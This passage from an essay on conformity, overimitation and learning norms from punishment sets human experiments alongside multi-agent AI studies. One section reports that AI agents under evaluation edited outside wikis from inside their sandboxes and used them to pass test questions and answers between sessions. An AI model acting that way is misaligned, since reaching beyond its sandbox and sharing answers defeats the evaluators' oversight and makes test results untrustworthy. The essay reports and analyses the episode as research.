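where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority (it is unrelated to the β in the hot stove formula), and h measures the model's own leaning towards A. For a model with no leaning in an almost evenly divided group, β has the same effect as f, so a β above 1 amounts to a conformist bias.

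A group can get stuck on an opinion that its members don't favour if β is above 1 and h is small enough. With β = 2, this can happen when h is below about 0.27. If h is 0.2, each agent in an evenly divided group would choose A 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone supports B at the start, support for B can stay at about 94 per cent for a very long time.

By this calculation, groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the formula by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model didn't favour. It correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered.

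Adding agents temporarily could also change a group's opinion permanently. Gemma agents that started evenly divided settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification", the group switched to that opinion and didn't switch back after the added agents left. By contrast, even 225 agents that always opposed renewable energy couldn't permanently turn a group against it.

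De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call this collective misalignment, which is a strong term for what they measured. Many of the opinions concerned taste or ordinary politics, and none led to action. The agents had no information except what the others supported, and several of the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Still, the experiments show that testing one agent alone may not reveal what a group of identical agents will settle on. A better safety test would measure whether agents that back up files before deleting them stop doing so when they join a group that doesn't.

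### Agents that copied each other on a wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the restricted environments they worked in. They used the wikis to share questions and answers from a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki pages.

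De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. They compared where each agent wrote, what it called itself and how it worded its messages with what it could have seen beforehand. A page that made up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing from that list. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. For each rise of ten percentage points in a form of wording's share of the page, the chance that an agent used it rose by about eight to nine points.

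These agents copied roughly in proportion to what they saw (f = 1 or slightly less), so they showed no conformist bias. The opinion experiments may have had a different result because they gave agents a complete list and a choice between two answers, while the wiki agents had many options and a test to pass. The wiki evidence is less direct, because nobody recorded which pages the agents read, and agents with the same task might have made similar choices without copying.

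Proportional copying doesn't systematically erase rare practices, but it gives whoever writes first a large influence. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia simulated agents that built names from pieces of the last 30 names and invented a new piece 7 per cent of the time. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, even though the agents ignored whether a name was useful and who had used it.

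The agents' existing habits were harder to displace than a term coined on the wiki. Agents that saw only "confirmed" in lower case on a page still wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time. Agents that saw only "#4" for the fourth round of the test wrote "R4", a rival term coined on the wiki, 5 per cent of the time. A precaution learned in training might persist in the same way, but one that existed only on the page would depend on what earlier agents had written, which on this wiki included answers to the test.

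## Copying unnecessary actions

The agents on the German wikis copied names and phrases roughly in proportion to how often they saw them, whether or not the words helped. People also copy actions that visibly contribute nothing to the goal, which psychologists call overimitation. It may be a by-product of a good rule for dangerous tasks, because a learner who can't tell which step removes a poison is safer copying every step. But that explains only part of what children do in experiments, and children copy more selectively than the early results suggested.

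### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared young chimpanzees with children aged three and four. An experimenter showed each learner how to get food out of a box, mixing necessary actions with useless ones. Zimmer (2005), writing in *The New York Times*, described the box as painted black, with a bolt across the top, a door on one side and the food in a tube behind the door. One useless action was poking a tool through a hole in the top, which a barrier separated from the food.

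Both the children and the chimpanzees tended to copy the useless actions when the box was black and hid the barrier inside. Horner and Whiten then used a transparent box, and the chimpanzees left out the useless actions while the children kept performing them.

Only the transparent box tests for overimitation. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, excludes copying on opaque boxes because a learner who can't see the mechanism has good reason to think that any deliberate action might matter. Cassava processing resembles the opaque box, since people can't see what each step does to the cyanide.

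There is still no good evidence that other apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023). People do, and they do it more as they get older. In the standard transparent-box task, British 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless actions, preschool children copied many, and adults copied nearly all. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, remark that this is harder to explain in adults than in children. Whiten and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found that children and adults copied a stranger's useless actions even when they didn't know they were in an experiment, so the copying isn't just a way of pleasing experimenters.

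### Three explanations

According to the causal account, children copy unnecessary actions because they mistake them for causes of the result. A child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object would automatically assume that everything the adult does is necessary. If so, the child should keep copying when alone, in a hurry or told to be efficient, but should stop if the action couldn't affect the result.

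Ben Kenward and colleagues proposed instead that children see the unnecessary actions as norms. A child may know that tapping a box doesn't open it and still think that people are supposed to tap it when they open it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* that such a child should expect everyone to follow the norm and should regard leaving out the tap as a mistake. The child should also be able to set the norm aside when it conflicts with a more important one.

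According to the affiliation account, children copy in order to resemble the demonstrator or to be liked. If so, they should copy more when the demonstrator is present and friendly, but they would have no obvious reason to correct a third person who does things differently.

### Can children help it?

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tested the causal account by trying to stop children from overimitating. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again adding a useless action. Before leaving the room, he told each child to get the turtle out however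 they liked.

The children performed the useless actions far more often than children who had not watched him. Those who had done best in training copied as much as the rest. The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and, pretending to be in a rush, asked them to check whether the turtles were back in place. Copying fell on one of the three objects, but the rate was still about four times that of children who had seen no demonstration. It did not fall detectably on the other two. In a further experiment, warning 29 other children to ignore anything "silly and extra" made no detectable difference.

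Children did stop copying when the useless action could have no physical effect. Before hearing that warning, the same 29 children saw an object with two halves. A connector joined the halves for some children but not for others. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. Children often copied the useless action when the halves were joined, but when the halves were separate, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

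This is good evidence that beliefs about causes matter, because a child who only wanted to follow a norm or please the experimenter could have copied him in both cases. But these children were alone, and the experimenter had just praised them for spotting useless actions, so they were under little social pressure to copy. Hoehl and colleagues cite other studies in which the experimenter stayed in the room and children did copy actions that had no physical connection with the reward. In one later experiment, most three- and four-year-olds overimitated at first but dropped the useless actions once the experimenter said the study was over.

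### Copying actions they think are silly

If children copied only because they misread causes, they should think the actions they copied were useful. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested this with 94 children aged five to eight. The tasks were easy to understand, such as taking a toy duck out of a transparent box, and each included a useless action, such as tapping the lid twice. The experimenter asked the children to get the duck out as quickly as possible, but 62 per cent of them still copied a useless action at least once in five tasks.

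Afterwards, the children rated each action on a five-point scale from sensible, marked by a smartly dressed man, to silly, marked by a clown. They rated the useless actions as sillier than the necessary ones by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the task. They also tended to rate the actions they had copied as sillier than those they had left out, but this difference was only just statistically reliable and shouldn't carry much weight. More importantly, the children often copied actions without believing that the actions worked.

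These children were older than those in the 2007 experiments, so both findings could be right. Younger children may misread causes more often, while older ones copy mainly for social reasons. But Kenward and colleagues found signs that five-year-olds copy for social reasons. Before the children's turn at the box, they asked them which actions they would perform and why. The children could explain the necessary action, but most who planned to perform the useless one couldn't say why. Many weren't sure whether it was necessary, whereas the causal account describes a firm mistaken belief that it is. However, a child may believe something without being able to explain it.

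### Norms, harm and company

The best evidence for the norm account comes from what children say to others. *Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) found that children criticised a puppet for leaving out a useless action and said that what it did was incorrect. They did this more when an adult had presented the actions as a customary activity than when the adult had presented them as a way to get a result. Wanting to be like the adult doesn't explain why a child would correct a puppet, unless the child also thinks that everyone should do the task the adult's way.

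In a 2016 experiment by the same group, the useless action destroyed a valuable item belonging to the experimenter. Children copied it less often than when it did no harm, whether or not the adult had presented it as customary. This fits the norm account, because a rule against destroying people's belongings should outweigh a rule about how to open a box. It doesn't rule out the other accounts, because a child who thought the action was necessary might give up the reward to avoid the damage, and a child who wanted the experimenter's approval might not want to ruin her things. It does show that children consider the damage copying will do, at least when they can see it.

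Children are also more likely to copy useless actions when the person who demonstrated them is in the room. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had children watch two adults open a box, only one of whom added useless actions. One adult then left, and the other gave the children the box. Children performed the useless actions if the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, and left them out if that adult had gone. In Marsh and colleagues' study, children who watched a person in the room copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video.

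*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied helpful and antisocial demonstrators equally, and preferred the helpful ones only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task. This also fits poorly with the affiliation account, which would predict more copying of nice people. Wanting to be like the demonstrator may affect which known method a child chooses without explaining the child's first attempt at a new one.

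Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the results. They think children usually start out willing to copy the adult. Children copy less if the task seems to be about getting a result efficiently, and more if someone is watching or the adult speaks as if there were a proper way to do it. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) describes children as choosing strategically between copying an outcome and copying how someone reached it, and suggests that this helps them learn from watching people work together.

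### Aka children copied less

Nielsen and colleagues called overimitation a universal human trait after finding it in San children in southern Africa. San and Aboriginal Australian children overimitated as often as children in Brisbane, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017). But many of these communities have had schools and close contact with Western societies for decades.

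*Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) studied two neighbouring peoples in the rainforest of the Central African Republic. The Aka are hunter-gatherers, and none of those who took part had been to school. The Ngandu are farmers who have had a primary school for at least 40 years. A local man from the learner's own people showed three times how to get bubble gum out of a transparent box, using four unnecessary actions and two necessary ones.

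Among children aged four to seven who got the gum, nine of 15 Aka and two of 13 Ngandu skipped every useless action. About one in nine Aka adults skipped them all. In earlier studies with similar boxes, no British children of about the same age mainly used the efficient method. Skipping the useless actions saved about 17 seconds.

The study is evidence against the claim that overimitation appears everywhere in early childhood. It doesn't show that the Aka lack the tendency, because Aka adults overimitated about as much as Western adults. With only 15 children in the sample, the true share of Aka children who skip the useless steps could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. Hoehl and colleagues overstate the result when they say these children showed almost no overimitation, since six of the 15 copied at least one useless action.

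Berl and Hewlett suggest that schooling may teach children to treat an adult's demonstration as a lesson. They also point out that the Aka value personal autonomy and treat adults and children as equals, and that the tools Aka children use tend to have visible workings. The study can't separate these explanations, because Aka and Ngandu children differ in all these ways. Comparing Aka children who go to school with those who don't would help separate them.

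Aka children nevertheless learn to live in a rainforest, mostly by watching, copying and taking part. This suggests that children don't need to copy visibly useless actions to learn a difficult way of life. They might still copy every step of preparing a poisonous food, because they couldn't see which steps were useless.

### When copying everything is safer

Suppose a recipe has eight steps, one of which removes a poison, and a cook can't tell which. If she drops a step at random, she has a one in eight chance of leaving the poison in. If c is what a step costs her and L is the harm from poisoning, dropping one is worthwhile only when

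c > L / 8

If a poisonous berry does 1,000 units of harm, as assumed earlier, skipping a step is worthwhile only if the step takes more than 125 units of effort, about the value of a dozen safe berries. A cook who could see that a step did nothing would skip it however little effort it took. Copying everything is therefore a good rule when it is unclear what each step does, and overimitation may result from children applying that rule to tasks where they can see what each step does.

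Children's behaviour partly matches this reasoning. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children aged six and seven copied more when the box was opaque, and more when they knew that someone had taught the demonstrator. Children aged four and five did not copy more in either case.

Whiten and colleagues also discuss a more flexible rule, "copy-all, refine later", in which learners copy every step at first and drop the useless ones as they gain experience. This works for puzzle boxes, where a learner who makes a mistake loses only a treat. Dropping steps is dangerous when food is poisonous, because a cook who leaves out a vital step, as with cassava, may see no harm for years.

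Copying everything also has a drawback that appears only when conditions change. Useless steps build up because nobody can safely remove them. They only waste time until a cook has to hurry, as the women of Bandundu did when traders wanted roots quickly. If a cook has time for only six steps and chooses them at random, she has a 75 per cent chance of keeping the one vital step in an eight-step recipe, but only a 50 per cent chance if earlier cooks have padded the recipe to 12 steps.

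A cook who has learned the recipe as a single routine also won't know which step to extend in a drought. If the village switches to a harmless variety of cassava, she may keep doing all the work unnecessarily.

Some experiments suggest how learners might update what they have copied. Stefanie Hoehl and others showed five-year-olds a method with useless actions and then an efficient one. Children readily switched if the second adult spoke to them and showed them the efficient method directly. But if an adult had taught them the first method, they did not switch after only watching someone who ignored them use the efficient one. In another experiment, children who had explored the box on their own before seeing a demonstration copied fewer useless actions. So learners may need someone to teach them a better method, or may need to understand already how the old one works. They can't easily get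 that understanding by exploring if the danger is a slow poison.

### Language models in a group with a hidden rule

Children sometimes copy useless actions because they take them for norms, but they can stop when copying does harm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can separate a group's norm from habits that don't matter. In the experiment, Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, joined two insiders as a newcomer in answering hard multiple-choice questions. Both insiders were GPT-5-nano.

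The insiders followed a norm that the newcomer didn't know. Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 such norms and made them arbitrary, so that a model could not already know them from its training. One required a tick symbol in every message, another a limit of 30 words, and another the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". (The next section discusses why groups might benefit from arbitrary rules.)

The newcomer first wrote an answer with its reasoning. If the message followed the norm, the insiders shared their own answers and reasoning, which the newcomer could use to revise its answer. If not, they excluded the newcomer as a sanction, replying only "No response" with no hint of what was wrong. Each run had 50 questions, with three rounds per question. At first, the newcomer mostly watched the insiders talk to each other, but it took part more often as the run went on.

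The newcomer rarely followed the norm when it could learn only from a record of its last ten discussions, and fewer than 30 per cent of its answers were correct. It did much better when the insiders shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, didn't solve the problem of following the norm.

The models might have been able to find the group's hidden rule if they had looked for it. The newcomer's instructions told it to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if others wouldn't engage, but not that the group might have a hidden rule. Still, the result shows a weakness, because a person who got "No response" several times would probably suspect one.

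Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, in which a second language model rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group. They tried four kinds:

- Direct Edit shows the second model some of the insiders' conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first asks it to describe the rule, and then to apply the description.
- Contrastive also shows it messages that the insiders refused to answer, and asks for the simplest rule that explains the difference.
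- Theory of Mind keeps a running estimate of what each insider believes the rule to be.

All four modules helped, and Direct Edit did best, with about 61 per cent of messages following the norm on average. The choice of second model mattered even more. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for two smaller models. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were fairly easy to follow, but those that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17 per cent of the time.

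Some of the differences had little to do with understanding rules. When the norm required messages to begin with an invented word, one of the smaller models, using Direct Edit, complied 62 per cent of the time if the word was "gramblix" but less than 2 per cent of the time if it was "zorbax".

### Copying quirks along with the norm

In the next experiment, individual insiders had quirks that the group didn't enforce, such as using a star symbol or the word "side", so the newcomer needed to copy only the norm. Systems that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The two modules most focused on exclusion, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat fewer quirks.

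The modules' written descriptions of the norms also included unnecessary requirements, so careless editing wasn't the only cause. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the symbol, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another run, the norm was to include a star, and the Contrastive module's description required "velmish" in every message.

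Wynn and colleagues call this overimitation, but it differs from what children do with a transparent box. A child can see that tapping the lid doesn't move the duck, whereas the newcomer has to compare messages to work out which feature persuades the insiders to answer. Its situation is more like that of the chimpanzees with the black box, who also copied everything. Copying quirks also did it little harm at this stage, so including every possible feature was a reasonable way to avoid exclusion.

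The second model's instructions in the Direct Edit module were to match the patterns in the conversations, so it was following them when it copied the quirks. The result for Contrastive is more informative, because its instructions called for the simplest rule and it had examples of failure for comparison.

To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both it and the modules about the limit. They also gave the insiders long quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A newcomer that copied these would have little room left for the answer or the norm.

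Performance collapsed for nearly every combination of module and model. Even with Gemma 4 31B, the best of the second models, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half under every module. The systems that had previously copied the most quirks dropped the most, which suggests that they kept copying and ran out of room, much as a cook following a padded recipe may skip the vital step when time is short.

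The result differs strikingly from that of the 2016 experiment on children, but the tests weren't equivalent. Children saw someone lose a valuable object because of an action, whereas the newcomer had to plan within a word limit. The newcomer experiment also changed two things at once. Long quirks could have made the norm harder to find among the insiders' messages, even for a system that copied none of them. Giving the insiders sonnets without limiting the newcomer's words would separate the two explanations.

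The results come from one small newcomer model and one set of questions. A larger newcomer might do better, although the memory-only version failed with Claude Sonnet, which suggests that size alone isn't enough. All the norms concerned message format, not danger. They were deliberately arbitrary, so a model couldn't use its knowledge of the world to tell the norm from the quirks, as it could for many safety constraints. An agent that sees colleagues back up files before deleting them and sign their messages with a star has an obvious reason to think the backup matters more. That knowledge wouldn't help with a precaution whose purpose the agent couldn't see.

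## Learning prohibitions from punishment

A learner that can't see what a precaution is for can still notice how others react when someone skips it. Most of the Fijian women expected their community to be angry with a woman who broke a food taboo, although they often disagreed about what the food would do to a baby. People can learn to avoid a food from this anger instead of from the harm the food causes. If a fish toxin harms a foetus, the mother may not find out until the birth, and she can't tell which meal caused it, but a neighbour who sees her eating moray eel can object immediately.

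Learning prohibitions from punishment protects people only if the group punishes behavior that is actually dangerous, because a learner can pick up a pointless prohibition as easily as a useful one.

### The credit assignment problem

It can be hard to work out which earlier action caused a later outcome. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a boy eats three wild foods a day, and one of them makes him ill 30 days later. He has eaten about 90 other helpings since then, and as far as he can tell, any of them could be the cause. If his aunt instead scolds him as he puts the harmful food in his mouth, only that food could be the reason for the scolding.

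Delay creates a further problem for many AI systems. Reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a system's behaviour to increase its reward, and they usually give less weight to later rewards and losses. They multiply a reward or loss that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a loss five steps away keeps 95 per cent of its weight, but one 100 steps away keeps only 37 per cent.

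### A simulated world with a poisonous berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether punishment could solve this problem. Their earlier version (2021) was titled *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. A "silly rule" is one that directly benefits nobody when followed.

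Each simulated population had 12 agents, eight of which foraged at a time on a grid with berries of 24 colours. A berry was worth 4 points, and berries grew back fast enough that the agents didn't have to compete. Pink berries were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and from then on each berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. Nobody could see that an agent was poisoned.

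Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour, which normally cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no taboo, punishing never paid.
- With a taboo on pink berries, an agent that ate one changed colour. The others could see this mark but the agent itself could not. Anyone who hit a marked agent received the 35 points it lost, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.
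- With an added taboo on a harmless berry, eating either kind led to the same mark.

The agents began with no concept of a rule or of breaking one. They received only their own points and an image of their surroundings, and had to learn everything else by reinforcement.

The group learned to avoid the poison when pink berries were taboo, but never learned to without a taboo. It also earned more in total with the taboo, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

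The agents learned to enforce the taboo before they learned to obey it. Early on, they stopped hitting unmarked neighbours. Hitting a marked neighbour earns 15 points and hitting an unmarked one loses 20, so an agent that can't yet recognise a mark gains from firing only if more than 57 per cent of its targets carry one. The agents then became better at catching marked neighbours, so successful punishments rose. They began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that. This order makes sense, because agents have little reason to obey a taboo until others enforce it. Leaving the poison aside, a berry worth 4 points is worth eating if the chance of losing 35 for it is below about 11 per cent.

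Adding the harmless taboo made the agents better at avoiding the poison. At first they broke taboos more often, since two kinds of berry were forbidden instead of one, and this led to more punishment. Later they ate fewer taboo berries, counting both kinds, than agents with only one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned.

However, the group's total earnings were higher with the added taboo only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a statistically reliable advantage in three of them, or two after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest that the losses from maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled the benefit later. Each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, the value of five berries.

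### Why a pointless taboo helped

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to enforcement being a more general skill than obedience. An agent that has learned to spot, chase and hit marked agents can enforce any taboo, but to obey one it must recognise a particular berry. The harmless taboo therefore gave the agents more practice at enforcement, and once punishment was quick and reliable, each agent could more easily learn which berries led to it.

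Two further results support this explanation. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.5) and just short of statistical significance. In a separate test outside training, each agent was alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the added taboo punished a marked agent more readily and avoided the pink berry more.

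Correlations between populations can't establish that practice was the cause. A more direct test would be to let agents practise on marked targets before any taboo exists, then introduce the taboo on pink berries. If practice is the cause, these agents should also learn faster.

People may need much less practice, since a villager who knows how to scold a child for eating moray eel already knows how to scold one for eating octopus. But people still have to learn when punishment is appropriate and how severe it should be. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that the informal rules about punishment vary greatly between societies, and examines whether people who watch others punish some violations can apply what they learn to new ones.

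### What the researchers built in

The most important assumption is that punishing a marked agent earned the punisher a net 15 points, almost as much as four berries. Without this reward, the punisher would have lost 20 points each time, and the agents would have had no reason to learn to punish. They stopped hitting each other fastest in the condition with no taboos. The simulation therefore shows how agents learn to enforce rules when enforcement is rewarded, but does not explain why it would be rewarded.

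Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker declared which acts were unlawful and people could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. Most people who frown at a neighbour gain nothing so tangible. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler reason for their reaction, which is that people tend to like what is familiar and find unexpected events unpleasant, so someone who sees unusual behaviour feels bad and becomes less friendly. If this is right, people will penalise unusual behaviour whether or not it is dangerous.

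The environment also marked every violation immediately and without error, and the researchers chose the taboo knowing which berry was poisonous. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, the first version of the work, that the norm already contained the information about cause and effect. Punishment spread that knowledge among agents that couldn't have discovered it themselves. A real group would first need another way to find the right taboo, such as the slow selection of better practices that Henrich proposes for cassava.

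### Harmless rules as a test of enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019), which introduced the term "silly rules", argues that such rules have a different benefit. They let people see whether a group enforces its rules at all, without waiting for someone to break an important one.

One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. Others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A newcomer who saw this would learn that the Awá react to breaches of these customs, even though the feathers had hurt nobody.

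In the mathematical model, two group members meet a third party, and one of the members acts as a bystander. The third party breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the other member gains 1 when it is followed and loses 1 when it is broken. A silly rule doesn't affect that member's payoff. In both cases, both members see whether the bystander is a punisher. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers, and anyone can leave.

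A member estimates the share of punishers as α / (α + β). The starting values of α and β reflect earlier beliefs, and α rises by one for each punisher encountered and β by one for each non-punisher. Suppose a member's confidence has been shaken, so that α is 1.2 and β is 0.8. The estimate is 60 per cent, but one encounter with a non-punisher lowers it to 40 per cent, and a member who relied on that figure alone would leave. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, the member can expect to observe ten bystanders for each interaction that matters. If six of those ten punish, the estimate stays at 60 per cent.

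Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 such members, 60 per cent of whom were actually punishers. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived the whole simulation, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. The earlier collapse was better for the members, because staying would have done them more harm than good.

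The argument depends on silly rules being only a small burden. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, a member expects to gain 0.1 from an interaction under an important rule, because half the time the member is the bystander and gains nothing. If punishers give up 0.02 in every interaction to show that they are punishers, they lose 0.2 over ten interactions. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at that rate of loss when their members were already confident about the share of punishers.

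The members in these simulations already belonged to the group, but a newcomer who knows its rules and doesn't know whether anyone enforces them has the same problem. An AI system that learns norms from sanctions has a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it may treat every enforced rule as equally important. This does little harm until the system can't follow them all, when it may give up an important rule as readily as a silly one. (The newcomer in *Reading the Room* also did badly when it had too few words for both the group's norm and its members' quirks.)

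### Punishment can preserve almost anything

Both arguments for silly rules assume that the group's other rules are good ones. If practice makes people better at enforcing rules, it also makes them better at enforcing harmful rules. Boyd and Richerson gave a 1992 paper the title *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The reasoning is simple. If breaking a rule brings a benefit b, and the breach leads to a sanction of size S with probability q, a self-interested person will follow the rule when

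q × S > b

This condition does not depend on whether the rule helps anyone. If people also punish those who fail to punish, enforcement can persist for the same reason. In the berry simulation, a taboo on the most nourishing berry would probably have spread too, as long as the punishment for eating it outweighed the extra points.

People can keep avoiding something even when nobody enforces the avoidance. *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning can explain the emergence* (2015), by Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson, reports four experiments with 120 people. Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015) describes the first, in which participants chose 20 times between two pictures, A and B. The researchers gave them a sample electric shock and told them that a wrong choice would bring another, but none ever came. Before choosing, participants watched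 a video of another person choosing A, without seeing the consequence.

Participants chose A more than 95 per cent of the time. When they instead had a chance to win cinema tickets, they chose A only 60 per cent of the time. When the threatened punishment was arbitrary, they copied less than 70 per cent of the time.

In the fourth experiment, ten people watched the original video, ten more watched choices made by someone in the first ten, and so on for five generations. The last generation still chose A 95 per cent of the time. If each generation had copied the previous generation's choices one by one and made a mistake 5 per cent of the time, the share would have fallen to about 80 per cent. Lindström and Olsson's simulation suggests that the share stayed high because avoiding an expected punishment is rewarding in itself, so each choice of A that brought no shock encouraged people to choose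 A again. As with the hot stove effect, people who avoid B can't find out that it is harmless.

The participants chose sensibly, since they had good reason to believe that one picture was dangerous and lost nothing by choosing A. Real taboos can do harm, as when a pregnant woman gives up a food that would have been good for her. Paying people a little to choose B in this experiment would show how much they will give up to avoid an empty threat.

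### Norms without reward

These accounts treat a sanction as a loss that learners try to avoid. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain norms without assuming any reward. (Joel Leibo and Raphael Köster worked on both this theory and the berry simulation.) The theory models a person as having something like a language model in the brain, trained on the surrounding culture. The person acts by completing a pattern, in effect predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like this one.

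Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, this continuation becomes less likely, and she may eat the banana instead. She doesn't have to imagine a penalty or weigh it against the taste. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can put it into words. People learn implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, from repeated experience and find them hard to state.

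On this view, a sanction is partly a message about what the group accepts, and bystanders can learn from it too. A child who sees her brother scolded for touching a mushroom may leave mushrooms alone from then on. The pattern completion account fits this child better than the berry simulation does, because the simulated agents learned only from their own experience, and the early part of their training alone lasted 200 million steps.

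Leibo and colleagues also object that models based on reward depend heavily on numbers that the modeller must choose. In the berry simulation, for example, if hitting a marked agent had earned 15 points instead of 35, the punisher would have lost 5 points overall each time. The agents would then have had no reason to punish, so there would have been no enforcement to learn from.

The theory has weaknesses of its own. Leibo and colleagues accept that it explains less about how children acquire culture or how norms first arose, because it starts with adults who already know their culture. They also claim that it can explain everything that rewards explain, which makes it hard to test. For example, Lindström and Olsson's participants copied the same kind of video far more when they risked a shock than when they could win a prize. Pattern completion can account for this, because participants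 know that people play safe when shocks are possible, but it could probably have accounted for the opposite result too.

An experiment could compare the accounts by telling people that nobody will enforce a burdensome rule any more, while letting them see others still following it. People who obey only to avoid sanctions should soon break the rule, while people who obey because they are completing a pattern should keep to it for longer. Language models may learn in both ways, since their first stage of training is pattern completion and later stages often use scores as rewards.

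### Language model agents with a shared stock of fish

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let groups of language model agents punish each other. The agents shared a stock of fish that grew back between rounds. Each agent chose how hard to fish, could give up some of its own payoff to punish another, and learned how well some of the others were doing. The group also voted on a common norm, which every agent then received as text. Nobody told the agents how their actions affected their payoffs. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

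The clearest evidence about punishment comes from simpler programs that followed fixed formulas. When the researchers switched punishment off partway through, these programs stopped cooperating and used up the fish faster. Unlike in the berry simulation, punishing brought them no reward. They punished because the researchers had programmed them with a tendency to do so, so this simulation doesn't explain why anyone would enforce a norm either.

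For the language models, Gupta and colleagues never switched punishment off. They removed the common norm, the information about others' success, or both, and measured how long groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B lasted:

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16 |
| Information about others' success only | 18 |
| Common norm only | 27 |
| Both | about 23 |

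(The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.) A common norm seems to have helped more than seeing who was successful. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery can be the ones that take too much. But the norm didn't help every model equally. With only the norm, groups of GPT-4o lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

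These models are now well behind the best available, and the results don't show whether sanctions affected them. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the runs with the common norm but without punishment.

### When a penalty misses the harm

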